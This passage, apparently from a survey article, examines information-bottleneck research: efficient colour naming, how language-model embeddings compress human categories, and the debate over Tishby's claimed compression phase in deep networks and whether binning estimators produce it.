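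Showing that languages are efficient doesn't show how they became so. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe most explanations based on efficiency as accounts of how something could have happened, and point to ease of learning as a rival explanation. The two may work together. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) simulated neural networks that learned colour words from earlier networks and used them to communicate. Learning and communication together led to efficient, human-like systems more clearly than either did alone. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) found similar efficiency in networks that played a colour game, and traced it to the networks having to use separate symbols. Human biology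 may therefore not be necessary. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also cite some direct evidence about change over time, from a study of Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, which gained finer colour terms over 40 years and stayed close to the limit throughout.

Researchers have extended the method to other vocabularies, as in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019). Colour suits the method well because psychologists have measured how similar colours look. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) objects that applications to subjects without such measurements often rest on "ad hoc choices" about how speakers represent what they want to say.

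Zaslavsky and colleagues give each colour chip a meaning before any compression takes place, and the code then sorts those meanings into words. This order matters for the argument from relevance to meaning. Their results support the view that efficiency helps determine where "blue" ends and "green" begins, but don't bear on why either word is about colour.

### Human categories and language models

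Human colour words came out close to optimal, but in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) report that language models compress everyday categories such as "bird" and "furniture" more efficiently than people do. They suggest that people give up efficiency to keep a richer sense of meaning.

The researchers digitized three classic psychological studies from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. Participants in those studies had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for instance, counts as a better example of a bird than a bat does. The researchers then took embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, for the same items from more than 40 models. They made three comparisons.

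The first was between categories. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorted the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clusters scored about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. The figures for the input layer, where the model has not yet used any context, are less clear. The main text gives an average of about 0.45, but the individual scores in the appendix are all below 0.3.

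The second comparison tested whether models capture typicality. If a model represents birds as people do, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) used the same ratings and also found little agreement. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, had higher correlations, from 0.35 to 0.44. On the smallest set of words, the highest correlation (0.53) came from the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match captions with pictures.

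The claim about efficiency rests on the third comparison. Shani and colleagues scored each grouping by

I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance of an item from the centre of its cluster),

where C is the cluster and lower scores are better. With β = 1, the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested.

That result was almost guaranteed. The distances are measured between a model's embeddings, and k-means looks for clusters that make those distances small, whereas people didn't choose their categories to suit the embeddings. If a model puts "orange" near "purple" because the two words occur in similar sentences, the category of fruit gets a worse score for including oranges, even though oranges are fruit. The comparison therefore shows that human categories aren't the tightest clusters in a model's own space, but it can't show that models compress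 more efficiently than people or that people keep more meaning.

Shani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no external Y and use closeness within a cluster instead. This largely explains the conflict with the colour study, where Y was the colour and the distances came from human perception. They also found no significant correlation between their score and results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in 13 models (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). They take this as evidence that compression doesn't predict ability, but it could equally mean that the score is a poor measure of useful compression. A fairer comparison would fix an external Y, such as whether a thing can fly or is safe to eat, and test whether human categories or a model's clusters predict it better for the same number of bits.

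## Tishby's theory of how deep networks learn

For about fifteen years the bottleneck was a method for analysing data, with no special connection to neural networks. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017), Tishby connected the two in 2014, when he read a paper by the physicists David Schwab and Pankaj Mehta. They had found that one kind of deep network, in a particular case, works exactly like renormalization, a technique physicists use to describe a system on a coarser scale by leaving out its details. Tishby thought both were examples of a more general process of keeping the relevant information and dropping the rest.

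Tishby developed the theory with two of his students. A 2015 paper with Noga Zaslavsky described what information the layers of a good network should keep, and a 2017 paper with Ravid Shwartz-Ziv described how training produces such layers.

### Layers as successive summaries

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, start from the chain Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → …, along which information about the label Y cannot increase. An ordinary loss is computed only from the network's output, but we can use mutual information to evaluate every hidden layer too, by its position in the information plane, which has I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. A good layer lies close to the information curve.

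Tishby and Zaslavsky propose that each layer should make the following sum as small as possible for some β:

I(Tᵢ₋₁;Tᵢ) + β I(Y;Tᵢ₋₁|Tᵢ).

The first term is the number of bits the layer keeps about the layer before it, and the second is the label information it loses. Later layers correspond to lower values of β, so they keep little beyond the label, while early layers keep a lot of detail.

Tishby and Zaslavsky want compression because training data are limited. They cite a result by Shamir and colleagues that a small sample is enough to evaluate a code with few codewords, and conclude that "compression is thus necessary for generalization". This conclusion goes further than the result, which guarantees that compressed codes perform well on new data but doesn't show that other codes perform badly.

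Tishby and Zaslavsky also suggest a reason for having several layers. A single unit can only divide its inputs with a flat boundary, which is optimal if the input features are independent of one another within each class. When the features are correlated, the network needs further layers to untangle them. The same correlations determine where the bottleneck's phase transitions occur, so they conjecture that layers are best placed just past those transitions.

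The paper contains no experiments, and the path it draws through the information plane is hypothetical. It says there is "no reason to believe that current training algorithms" would reach the optimum, and calls for new ones. Some later summaries, including *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), trace the idea of two training phases to this paper, but the original paper doesn't discuss how layers move through the plane during training.

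### The 2017 experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked the layers during training. To calculate the mutual information directly, they needed a task with few enough possible inputs to list them all.

The input X can be pictured as a ball with 12 lamps spread evenly over its surface, each on or off. There are 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely patterns, so X has an entropy of 12 bits. The label is 0 or 1, and turning the ball doesn't change the probability of either. Rotation sorts the patterns into 64 groups, and the group contains all the information the pattern has about the label. A sufficient statistic therefore needs at most 6 of the 12 bits. The researchers set the rule so that each label applies about half the time, and added a little randomness. The pattern provides about 0.99 bits of information about the label,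 out of a possible 1.

The networks had tanh units in layers of width 12-10-7-5-4-3-2. (One figure caption in the paper gives 12-10-8-6-4-2-1 instead, which matches the 282 connections that Quanta Magazine reports.) The researchers trained them with SGD and the cross-entropy loss, and added no penalty for complexity.

To measure information, they divided the range of each unit, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal intervals. The state of a layer is a list of intervals, one for each unit. They ran all 4,096 patterns through the network and noted which ones produced the same list. A layer holds 12 bits about the input if every pattern produces a different list, and 1 bit if half the patterns produce one list and the other half produce another. They also measured information about the label over all 4,096 patterns, including those the network hadn't trained on, so it reflects generalization. They repeated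 everything 50 times with different starting weights and training samples.

Before training, the layers near the input held most of the information about both the input and the label, while the deeper layers had lost much of it through their random weights. Over the first few hundred epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training examples), information about the label rose in every layer. At roughly 350 epochs, information about the input began to fall slowly, and this compression took up most of the roughly 10,000 epochs of training. Both measures changed in similar ways across the 50 networks and ended at similar values.

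The rise in label information was expected, because lowering the cross-entropy loss has roughly that effect. But the fall in input information was surprising, because nothing in the loss rewards a network for discarding information about its input.

### Training with less data

The effect of compression depended on the amount of training data. In networks trained on 85 per cent of the patterns, label information kept rising while the layers compressed. With 5 per cent, about 205 patterns, both phases still occurred, but compression destroyed much of the label information the layers had gained. Networks trained on 45 per cent ended between the two.

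Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), includes a revised version of the paper, which describes the result with 5 per cent of the data as overfitting and attributes it mainly to the compression phase. Stopping the training early would have avoided it. A network learns which details are relevant only from its training examples, and with so few of them it discards details that matter for other examples. The middle layers ended up compressing the input less when the training set was larger, because more of the details had turned out to be useful.

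### Comparing the layers with the bottleneck

The researchers also tested whether trained layers satisfy the bottleneck equations:

1. They took a layer's forecasts, p(y|t), from the trained network.
2. They put these into the first bottleneck equation, which gives the encoder that the theory prescribes for any chosen β.
3. They looked for the β at which this encoder came closest to the layer's own, p(t|x).

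The layers were very close to the information curve, and β fell from one layer to the next. The slope of the curve at each layer's position also matched 1/β, as the theory requires.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. An optimal code must satisfy the equations, but other codes can satisfy them too, and the test gave each layer its own β and used that layer's own forecasts. Closeness to the curve proves little in this task, because the label is almost certain once the pattern is known. A code that records only the more likely label takes 1 bit and gives at least about 0.95 bits of information about the label, so the curve is nearly flat beyond 1 bit. Any layer that preserves almost all the label information must therefore lie just below the curve, however much else it keeps.

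### From noisy gradients to lost information

To explain the compression, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked at the gradients, the adjustments to the weights that SGD calculates from each batch of examples. For every layer they compared the average gradient with its variation from batch to batch. Their explanation runs as follows:

1. Early in training, most batches call for similar changes. The average gradient is much larger than the variation, so the weights drift steadily towards lower error, and label information rises.
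2. Once the network gets most training examples right, the average gradient becomes very small. The batches still differ, so the variation now dominates. This happened at about 350 epochs, when the paths turned in the information plane.
3. From then on the weights diffuse, wandering at random like a speck of dust in water, except that the gradient pushes them back whenever the training error rises.
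4. A random walk of this kind spreads out over all the weight settings that keep the error low. In the long run, the distribution of the weights has the highest entropy that the limit on the error allows.
5. This is said to maximize H(X|T) too, the uncertainty that the layer leaves about the input. Since H(X) stays at 12 bits, I(X;T) must then fall.

Quanta Magazine illustrates the idea with photographs of dogs, some with houses in the background. During training, some batches strengthen the link between houses and dogs and others weaken it, until the network forgets it.

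The argument is weakest where it moves from weights to inputs. A random walk increases the uncertainty about which weights the network has, but H(X|T) is the uncertainty about the input in a single network, whose weights have definite values at any moment. The 2017 argument doesn't show why more uncertainty about the weights should bring more uncertainty about the input.

Shwartz-Ziv, Amichai Painsky and Tishby try to fill the gap in a 2019 manuscript, which is also part of the thesis. They split the weights into their values at the end of the drift and a random part that has built up since. The random part stays small in directions that affect the loss. In the many directions that don't, it keeps growing and obscures the irrelevant features. From this they derive an upper limit on the information that passes from one layer to the next. The limit falls as diffusion goes on, whatever the activation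 function. But the supposed noise is calculated from the input, using weights that are fixed at any given moment, so a decoder that knew the weights wouldn't treat it as noise.

Shwartz-Ziv also reports that, in a test across different batch sizes, compression began later when the gradients became noisy later, and the relationship was roughly linear. This links the two events in time, but both might result from the training error levelling off.

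### Why more layers would help

The diffusion argument also led to an explanation of why deep networks have many layers. A random walk spreads in proportion to the square root of the time, so its entropy grows only as the logarithm of the time. Turned round, the time needed for an amount of compression ΔS grows exponentially:

Δt ∝ e^ΔS.

If several layers share the work, each starts from what the previous one has already compressed. Even if they take turns, the total time is a sum of small exponentials instead of one large one:

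e^(ΔS₁ + ΔS₂ + … + ΔS_K) ≫ e^ΔS₁ + e^ΔS₂ + … + e^ΔS_K.

Suppose a network has to discard 8 bits. One layer would need 2⁸ = 256 units of time, whereas four layers discarding 2 bits each would need 4 × 2² = 16. The saving depends on the steps being fairly large, since two steps of 1 bit take as long as one step of 2 bits.

In the experiments, deeper networks did learn in fewer epochs. Networks with five or six hidden layers reached their final positions in about half as many epochs as those with four. The layers nearest the output compressed first, and the earlier layers followed.

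Tishby's 2018 lecture slides, *The Information Theory of Deep Learning*, put a question mark after "exponentially". The 2019 manuscript replaced the exponential law with a power law, predicting that K layers shorten training by a factor of K^(1/α), where α describes how fast the weights wander. For ordinary diffusion, α is 0.5 and the factor is K². In the small task, the measured α was 0.55, which gives a factor of about K^1.8.

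The derivation of the new law has a serious flaw. It makes the time for a compression of ΔI proportional to (R/ΔI)^(1/α), where R depends only on the task. By that formula, a larger compression takes less time, and one big step is faster than many small ones, which contradicts the derivation's conclusion. The speed-up in the experiments may still be real, but extra layers change a network in many ways, so the speed-up isn't strong evidence for diffusion.

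### Reception and larger networks

Tishby summarized his theory by saying that "the most important part of learning is actually forgetting". It became widely known in August 2017, through a video of a talk he gave in Berlin. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote to him that it was rare to hear a really original idea that might answer a major puzzle. The physicist Kyle Cranmer told Quanta Magazine that the theory "somehow smells right" as a general principle of learning.

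Others had doubts. Brenden Lake, who studies how people learn handwritten characters, pointed out that a child can learn a new letter from a single example, with no long period of compression. Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist, said that some very large networks seem to generalize well without a compression phase. Engineers often stop training early, before such a phase could finish. Tishby replied that the networks Saxe had analysed weren't standard.

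Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had asked whether their findings would carry over to larger networks and real problems. They soon trained networks with 330,000 connections on the handwritten digits of MNIST and saw the same two phases, with a sharper transition between them. "I'm completely convinced now that this is a general phenomenon," Tishby told Quanta. The evidence for still larger networks is less direct. When Shwartz-Ziv tested a 32-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it was too big for him to estimate the mutual information, so he reported the gradients and the theoretical upper limit. The limit fell during diffusion. The revised paper leaves open why different layers settle at different points in the information plane.

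Tishby's claims nonetheless grew bolder. Three years after doubting that existing training methods could reach the optimum, he called deep networks trained with SGD "provably optimal universal learning machines" in *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, at least for problems that can be solved by successive refinement. In *The Information Theory of Deep Neural Networks and the Computational Benefits* (2019), he added that for large problems just two numbers, I(X;T) and I(T;Y), determine the trade-off between accuracy and the number of examples needed.

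### Four separate claims

The theory combines several claims that could be true or false independently:

- Training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. The 2017 paths show this directly, but for one small task, one activation function and one way of counting information. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) argues instead that fitting and compression act together at every step.
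- Gradient noise causes the compression. The evidence is that the two begin at about the same time. A stricter test is to train on all the examples at every step, which removes the differences between batches, and see whether the layers still compress.
- Compression causes good generalization. The networks trained on 5 per cent of the patterns compressed and got worse, so compression can't be enough by itself. Whether it is necessary is a separate matter, and Tishby conceded in his 2018 slides that networks can generalize well "without apparent layer compression".
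- Trained layers end up on the bottleneck limit. This could hold even if gradient noise had nothing to do with it, since some other process might bring the layers there.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tested the claims about the two phases, about gradient noise and about generalization, and concluded that none holds in general.

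## Whether the compression phase is real or an effect of measurement

The paths in the 2017 experiment showed how much information was left after Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted each unit's activity into 30 bins, not how much the layers held. The network doesn't use these bins, and most of the dispute over the compression phase is about whether the binning produced it.

### Infinite or constant information

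In a network without added noise, the input determines every unit's activity exactly. If the inputs vary continuously, I(X;T) is generally infinite before, during and after training, because exact real numbers can hold infinitely many bits. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, showed that the bottleneck objective for such networks is either infinite for almost all weights or piecewise constant (flat over ranges of weights, with jumps between them), so gradient-based methods can't minimize it.

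The constant case arises when the set of inputs is finite. As Alomrani (2021) explains in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications*, a network with tanh units almost always turns n different inputs into n different patterns of activity. A perfect decoder could identify the input from any layer, so I(X;T) stays at log₂ n throughout training, which is 12 bits for the 4,096 inputs of the 2017 task. Saxe and colleagues checked this by replacing the 30 bins with all the values a computer can distinguish, roughly 2³² per unit. Most layers stayed at 12 bits. Only the last and narrowest layers lost any information, near the end of training, when tanh outputs came so close to −1 or 1 that the computer rounded different outputs to the same number.

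The fitting phase depends on the bins too. A layer that identifies the input also contains all the information the input provides about the label, 0.99 bits in this task, even if the weights are still random. At full precision, most hidden layers' information about the label therefore could not increase during training.

Binning works roughly like adding noise to each unit, so it still measures how much information survives at a given resolution. But the analyst chooses that resolution, and a later layer can appear to hold more information than an earlier one, which the data processing inequality rules out for the real quantities. This happens because each layer passes its exact activity, not the binned copy, to the next.

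Two networks that always give the same answers can also have different measured values of I(X;T). Suppose that a hidden unit computes w₁X, the output multiplies this by w₂, and X follows a bell curve with variance 1. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves the network's answers unchanged. But if we add noise of variance 1 to the hidden unit for the calculation, I(X;T) is ½ log₂(1 + w₁²), which is 0.5 bits when w₁ is 1 and 3.3 bits when w₁ is 10.

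Exact mutual information wouldn't have this defect, but only because relabelling never changes it, and for the same reason it can fail to distinguish a better network from a worse one. Alomrani reports that Amjad and Geiger constructed pairs of networks with equal information in which one had a clearly better decision rule and coped better with noise.

### A network with three neurons

Saxe and colleagues explained the effect of the bins with the smallest network that shows it, which has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input X follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the hidden unit multiplies it by a weight w and applies tanh or ReLU. The input determines the bin, so I(X;T) is the entropy of the bins, which we can calculate from the share of inputs that land in each one. The table shows I(X;T) for bins of width 1/15, as in the 2017 experiment.

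| Weight w | I(X;T) with tanh, bits | I(X;T) with ReLU, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

With a small weight, the tanh unit's activity stays near zero and occupies only a few bins. At w = 1, it spreads almost evenly over all 30. With a large weight, most inputs drive the unit close to −1 or 1, so nearly all the activity falls into the two outermost bins. These are equally likely, so the binned activity carries about 1 bit of information. A ReLU unit outputs zero for the negative half of the inputs, but its outputs for the positive half spread over more bins as the weight grows.

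This network learns nothing, and the information rises and falls only because someone increases the weight. Real networks usually start with small weights that grow during training. In a tanh network the weights almost have to grow, because tanh is nearly a straight line near zero, and a network that stays in that region can compute only a weighted sum of its inputs. As the network learns anything more complicated, some of its units move towards the flat ends of tanh, and the information measured with evenly spaced bins falls.

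The flat ends could also explain why training is slow during the compression phase. Where the curve is flat, a small change in a weight hardly affects the output, so the gradients are tiny. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed the slowness to diffusion.

If the bins cause the fall in information, different bins should remove it. Saxe and colleagues spaced the bin borders evenly in the unit's input, wX, instead of its output, which makes the output bins very narrow near −1 and 1. With these bins, the information in the three-neuron model kept rising as the weight grew. They then measured the full tanh network from the 2017 experiment in the same way, and most of its layers no longer showed compression.

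### Tanh and ReLU in full networks

Saxe and colleagues used Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's code to reproduce both phases in the original tanh network, then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers. Since ReLU has no upper limit, they trained the network first, found the highest activity that any unit had reached, and divided the range up to that value into 100 equal bins. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Both networks performed well on new data.

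They repeated the comparison on MNIST with a larger network, whose hidden layers had 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units. Here they calculated the information using kernel density estimation, which treats each unit's activity as if it contained a fixed amount of random noise. The tanh layers compressed, but in the ReLU network only the output layer did, and that layer used an S-shaped curve. These results come from a single training run of each network, because the calculation took a lot of computing.

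They also tested two more activation functions on the original task, and the results fitted the explanation. Softsign, which flattens at both ends but more gradually than tanh, produced modest compression. Softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, produced none.

### Linear networks with exact formulas

A layer with several hidden units can lose information in ways that a single unit can't. Its units might become near copies of one another, or the layer might stop responding to some directions in the input. To exclude the influence of tanh or ReLU, Saxe and colleagues looked for these effects in linear networks, which have no such activation functions. A teacher network with fixed random weights generated the examples, with some noise in the answers, and a student network learned from them.

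When the inputs follow a bell curve, an exact formula gives the information in a student's layers once we assume a certain amount of noise. The researchers assumed noise with a variance of 1 and found that the students didn't compress. This finding depends on the assumed noise, but it can't be the result of a poor estimate. However, the inputs all varied by the same amount, and the teacher's random weights favoured none of them. In real data, the inputs that vary most may also be the most relevant, but the researchers did not test this.

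Some of these students generalized well. Others, with as many training examples as inputs, overfitted badly, although their information about the input changed in a similar way. The researchers also trained tanh networks on only 30 per cent of the patterns in the original task, and these compressed while overfitting modestly. Networks that compressed therefore sometimes generalized well and sometimes did not, and the same was true of networks that did not compress.

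The idea that a good network ignores irrelevant details may still be right. In another experiment, the student had 100 inputs, of which the teacher used only 30. The student's total information about the input did not fall during training. Its information about the 30 relevant inputs rose, while its information about the other 70 rose at first and then fell. The fall happened while the student was still learning the relevant inputs, so there was no separate compression phase. A plot of I(X;T) alone would not have shown this fall, because the gain in relevant information offset it.

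### Training without gradient noise

Saxe and colleagues tested whether gradient noise causes the compression by training with full-batch gradient descent, which calculates every step from all the training examples. The weights then follow a fixed path from their starting values, with no diffusion.

The tanh networks compressed as strongly as they had with SGD, and the ReLU networks again didn't compress. The shift to noisy gradients that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described also occurred in ReLU and linear networks that never compressed. In these experiments, gradient noise was neither necessary nor sufficient for compression.

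### Replies from Tishby's side

The dispute became public before the first version of Saxe and colleagues' critique appeared at the 2018 ICLR conference, which reviews submissions on an open website. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, report that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a response titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators, kernel density estimation and one based on the distances between neighbouring points, and still found no compression in ReLU layers.

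The complaint about estimation was partly right. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the highest activity in a ReLU network can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and between stages of training. If one set of bins covers the whole range, all the activity in a layer with low activity may fall into the lowest bin. The layer then seems to contain almost no information, and a later increase in its activity looks like a gain in information. Adding a fixed amount of noise causes the same problem.

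They therefore adapted the measurement to each layer at each stage of training. In one version, they placed the bin borders so that each bin held the same number of distinct activity values. In the other, they scaled the noise to the layer's highest activity. They trained small networks on the 2017 task from 50 random starting points for each activation function.

With ReLU, the results varied from one starting point to the next. Some networks compressed, some only gained information about the input, and in others the hidden layers hardly changed. Compression sometimes came before any fitting. Averaged over all 50 networks, the information stayed nearly constant. Networks using ELU, Swish or centred softplus, which also lack two flat ends, did compress on average, though less than those using tanh. Two flat ends are therefore not necessary for measured compression, but networks do not generally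 show a fitting phase followed by a compression phase.

A drawback of adaptive bins is that their boundaries change with the activity being measured. If every bin holds the same number of values, a layer with a single unit and no repeated values will always have the same measured entropy, whatever the unit has learned. In wider layers, the measure responds mainly to how the units vary together. It is useful for comparing activation functions because multiplying all of a layer's activity by ten doesn't change the result, but it isn't a more accurate estimate of the true I(X;T), which is still infinite or constant.

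Other researchers also found compression with ReLU. Noshad and colleagues developed an estimator that groups similar patterns of activity by hashing, which quickly sorts items into buckets. Lorenzen and colleagues report that this estimator showed both phases in the ReLU example that Saxe and colleagues had used as a counterexample. Noshad's group also found both phases on MNIST, in ordinary networks and in convolutional ones, which apply the same small filter across an image.

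Shwartz-Ziv cites these results in his thesis and replies to the critics on three points:

- On estimation, he argues that Saxe and colleagues missed compression in ReLU networks because they used a single range of bins and a fixed level of noise.
- On infinite information, he answers that researchers can add noise for the measurement alone or study networks that are noisy themselves. He cites work by Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues, who found that a noisy network can stand in for an ordinary one with similar performance and similar representations, and who traced its compression to clustering.
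- On generalization, he describes the linear networks as a toy example. This doesn't deal with the ReLU networks that generalized well without measured compression, unless the estimates for those were wrong.

He also discusses invertible networks, which classify images very well even though the input can be reconstructed exactly from every layer. He hypothesizes that they gradually separate the relevant parts of the input from the irrelevant parts, which the final classification step can then drop. This would organize the information without reducing I(X;T) in the hidden layers.

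His reply does not answer the full-batch experiment. He also concedes in his concluding chapter that the evidence on generalization is mixed. He cites a study by Cheng and colleagues that found a clear link between compression and generalization, and one by Marylou Gabrié and colleagues that concluded there may be none. He asks whether poor estimators could explain the disagreement.

### Results that depend on the estimator

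In 2020 Bernhard Geiger, Amjad's co-author, reviewed the experiments that had used the information plane. From his table, Lorenzen and colleagues list six studies that found a compression phase, six that didn't and nine with mixed results, including Gabrié's. Shwartz-Ziv himself, with Alex Alemi, wrote one of the six that found no compression. They studied infinitely large collections of infinitely wide networks, for which they could calculate the information with formulas.

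The number of studies on each side can't settle the question, because the studies differ in their networks and training methods as well as their estimators. Even for ReLU networks trained on MNIST, Saxe and colleagues found no compression when they assumed a fixed amount of noise, while Noshad and colleagues found it with an estimator based on hashing. Shwartz-Ziv describes two more cases. Charlie Nash and colleagues trained a second network to generate images from a layer's activity, used it to estimate the information, and observed compression. Adar Elad and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate mutual information directly. They found no compression in ordinary training but did when they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

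Chelombiev and colleagues also found that a penalty on large weights made ReLU networks compress, and that these networks kept improving on new data instead of overfitting. The penalty drew all the layers towards a single point in the information plane. This agrees with Tishby's view that compression can accompany good learning, but not with his account of its cause, because here the compression came from the penalty on large weights.

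Comparisons on a single network are more informative than the survey because only the measurement changes. When Chelombiev and colleagues measured one trained ReLU network with both adaptive and fixed bins, the adaptive bins showed clear compression in its hidden layers and the fixed bins showed much less. Saxe and colleagues had already made compression disappear from most layers of a tanh network by moving the bin borders.

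### Networks that round their own numbers

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the problem by building the bins into the network. After each layer, their networks rounded every unit's activity to one of 256 values and passed only the rounded value to the next layer. Such 8-bit networks are common on phones. Any information removed by the rounding was lost to later layers, and the researchers could calculate the information exactly, without an estimator.

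They trained these networks on the 2017 task, with tanh or ReLU in the hidden layers. The results gave each side some support:

| Part of the network | Fitting phase | Compression phase |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | yes | yes |
| Last hidden layer, tanh | yes | yes |
| Earlier hidden layers, tanh | yes | no |
| Hidden layers, ReLU | yes | no |

Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the original observation was not just an artefact of binning, since some compression remained when they measured the information exactly. But the ReLU layers didn't compress, which agrees with Saxe and colleagues, and most of the tanh layers didn't either. Networks with many units per layer lost no information even at low precision, because a wide layer can still give each input its own pattern. For example, ten units with 256 possible values each can form 2⁸⁰ patterns.

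Another way to avoid the problem is to measure how well a decoder can reconstruct the input, instead of estimating mutual information. Schneider and Prabhushankar did this in *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, using ReLU networks of two standard designs, ResNet and VGG, on four datasets of small images. At intervals during training, they trained a new decoder to reconstruct the images from a layer's activations. The reconstruction error stayed almost constant at first, then fell, and rose late in training. The pattern was clearest near the output and disappeared in layers close to the input.

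They explain the late rise with a simplified one-layer network, in which some examples show the features of their class strongly and others weakly. The network reaches high confidence on the strong examples first. While its confidence differs between the two kinds, a decoder can use the difference to tell them apart. Later its confidence is close to the maximum for both, so the outputs become nearly equal and the reconstruction gets worse. This resembles Tishby's two phases but does not require gradient noise.

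A decoder's failure doesn't prove that the information is gone, since a better decoder might still find it. But the change seems to matter in practice. When Schneider and Prabhushankar trained networks on one task to prepare them for another, they got better results by stopping well before accuracy on the first task peaked.

### What remains of the original claims

The claim that training has two phases holds only in a weaker form. Some networks lose measurable information about the input after an initial gain, and this happens most reliably with tanh activations and in layers near the output. No hidden layer has to go through this compression to learn, and it isn't the general law of deep learning that Tishby believed it was.

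The evidence is strongest against the claim that gradient noise causes compression. Tanh networks compress in the same way when they are trained without any random differences between steps, so those differences can't be the general cause. The timing of compression and noisy gradients may still be related, as Shwartz-Ziv found.

Networks can generalize well without measured compression in their hidden layers, and compression there doesn't guarantee good generalization. Chelombiev and colleagues found no significant correlation between compression and generalization in hidden layers, either across initializations or across activation functions. They did find one in the output layer, which is less surprising because a classifier that gives confident answers has to map many inputs to nearly the same output.

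The claim that trained layers reach the bottleneck limit, which Saxe and colleagues didn't test, depends on the same binning. At full precision, most layers of the 2017 network would carry 12 bits of information about the input, although 1 bit is enough to capture nearly everything about the label. The layers come close to the limit only when their activations are binned.

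## Compression as the clustering of a layer's activity

The information that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured in 2017 fell during training even though their bins stayed fixed, so the network itself must have changed. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) found that the layer's responses to inputs of the same class were moving closer together. To show this, they first built networks in which I(X;T) really can fall.

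### Noise inside the network

In these networks every hidden unit adds a small random number to its output. The number comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so a layer computes

Tᵢ = fᵢ(Tᵢ₋₁) + noise.

Saxe and colleagues had also assumed noise, but only to measure the information. Here the noise is present during training and the next layer receives the noisy values, so whatever the noise blurs is lost to the rest of the network. I(X;T) is therefore finite, depends on the weights and obeys the data processing inequality.

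A little noise hardly affects performance. On 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a convolutional network made 50 errors without noise, 51 with σ = 0.1, 86 with σ = 0.2 and about 2,200 with σ = 0.5. At the lower noise levels, the noisy network's internal activity also resembled that of the ordinary network, so the noisy network is a reasonable stand-in for the ordinary one.

### Points too close to tell apart

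Engineers have long studied the same situation in noisy channels. A sender chooses one of several voltages, and the receiver gets that voltage plus some noise. The receiver can easily distinguish voltages that are much further apart than the size of the noise, but not voltages that are closer together than that. In a noisy layer, the position of each input's activity corresponds to a voltage. I(X;T) is then roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that a receiver could tell apart.

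Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate this with one tanh unit and four equally likely inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 to the other. Training places the boundary between the classes near 2.3, so the unit computes approximately tanh(w(x − 2.3)), where the weight w grows from zero during training. The table shows the unit's output before noise for three values of w, and the information that remains after adding noise with σ = 0.01.

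| Weight w | x = −3 | x = −1 | x = 1 | x = 3 | I(X;T), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.990 | −0.929 | −0.572 | 0.336 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −1.000 | −0.997 | −0.862 | 0.604 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.993 | 0.8 |

At w = 0 all four outputs coincide and the unit carries no information. As w grows, the outputs move apart until a receiver could identify every input from them. As w grows further, the outputs for −1 and −3 merge on the flat end of tanh, and the output for 1 later joins them. The remaining 0.8 bits are exactly the information that the input carries about the class.

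If the noise is much stronger, the three inputs of the first class are indistinguishable from the start, so the information doesn't change as they draw together. It only rises, as the two classes separate.

### What the bins measured

Goldfeld and colleagues next added noise of σ = 0.005 to the network from the 2017 experiment. The information in its fifth layer rose early in training and began to fall around epoch 80, when the inputs started to form clusters.

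They then trained the same network with a penalty that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stops a layer from stretching its input enough to reach the flat ends of tanh. The clusters and the compression both disappeared. Accuracy on new data was 98 per cent, compared with 97 without the penalty. The loss on new data, which had begun to rise at about epoch 3,200 without the penalty, no longer rose. Suppressing compression therefore did not worsen performance on new data, though this is one small task.

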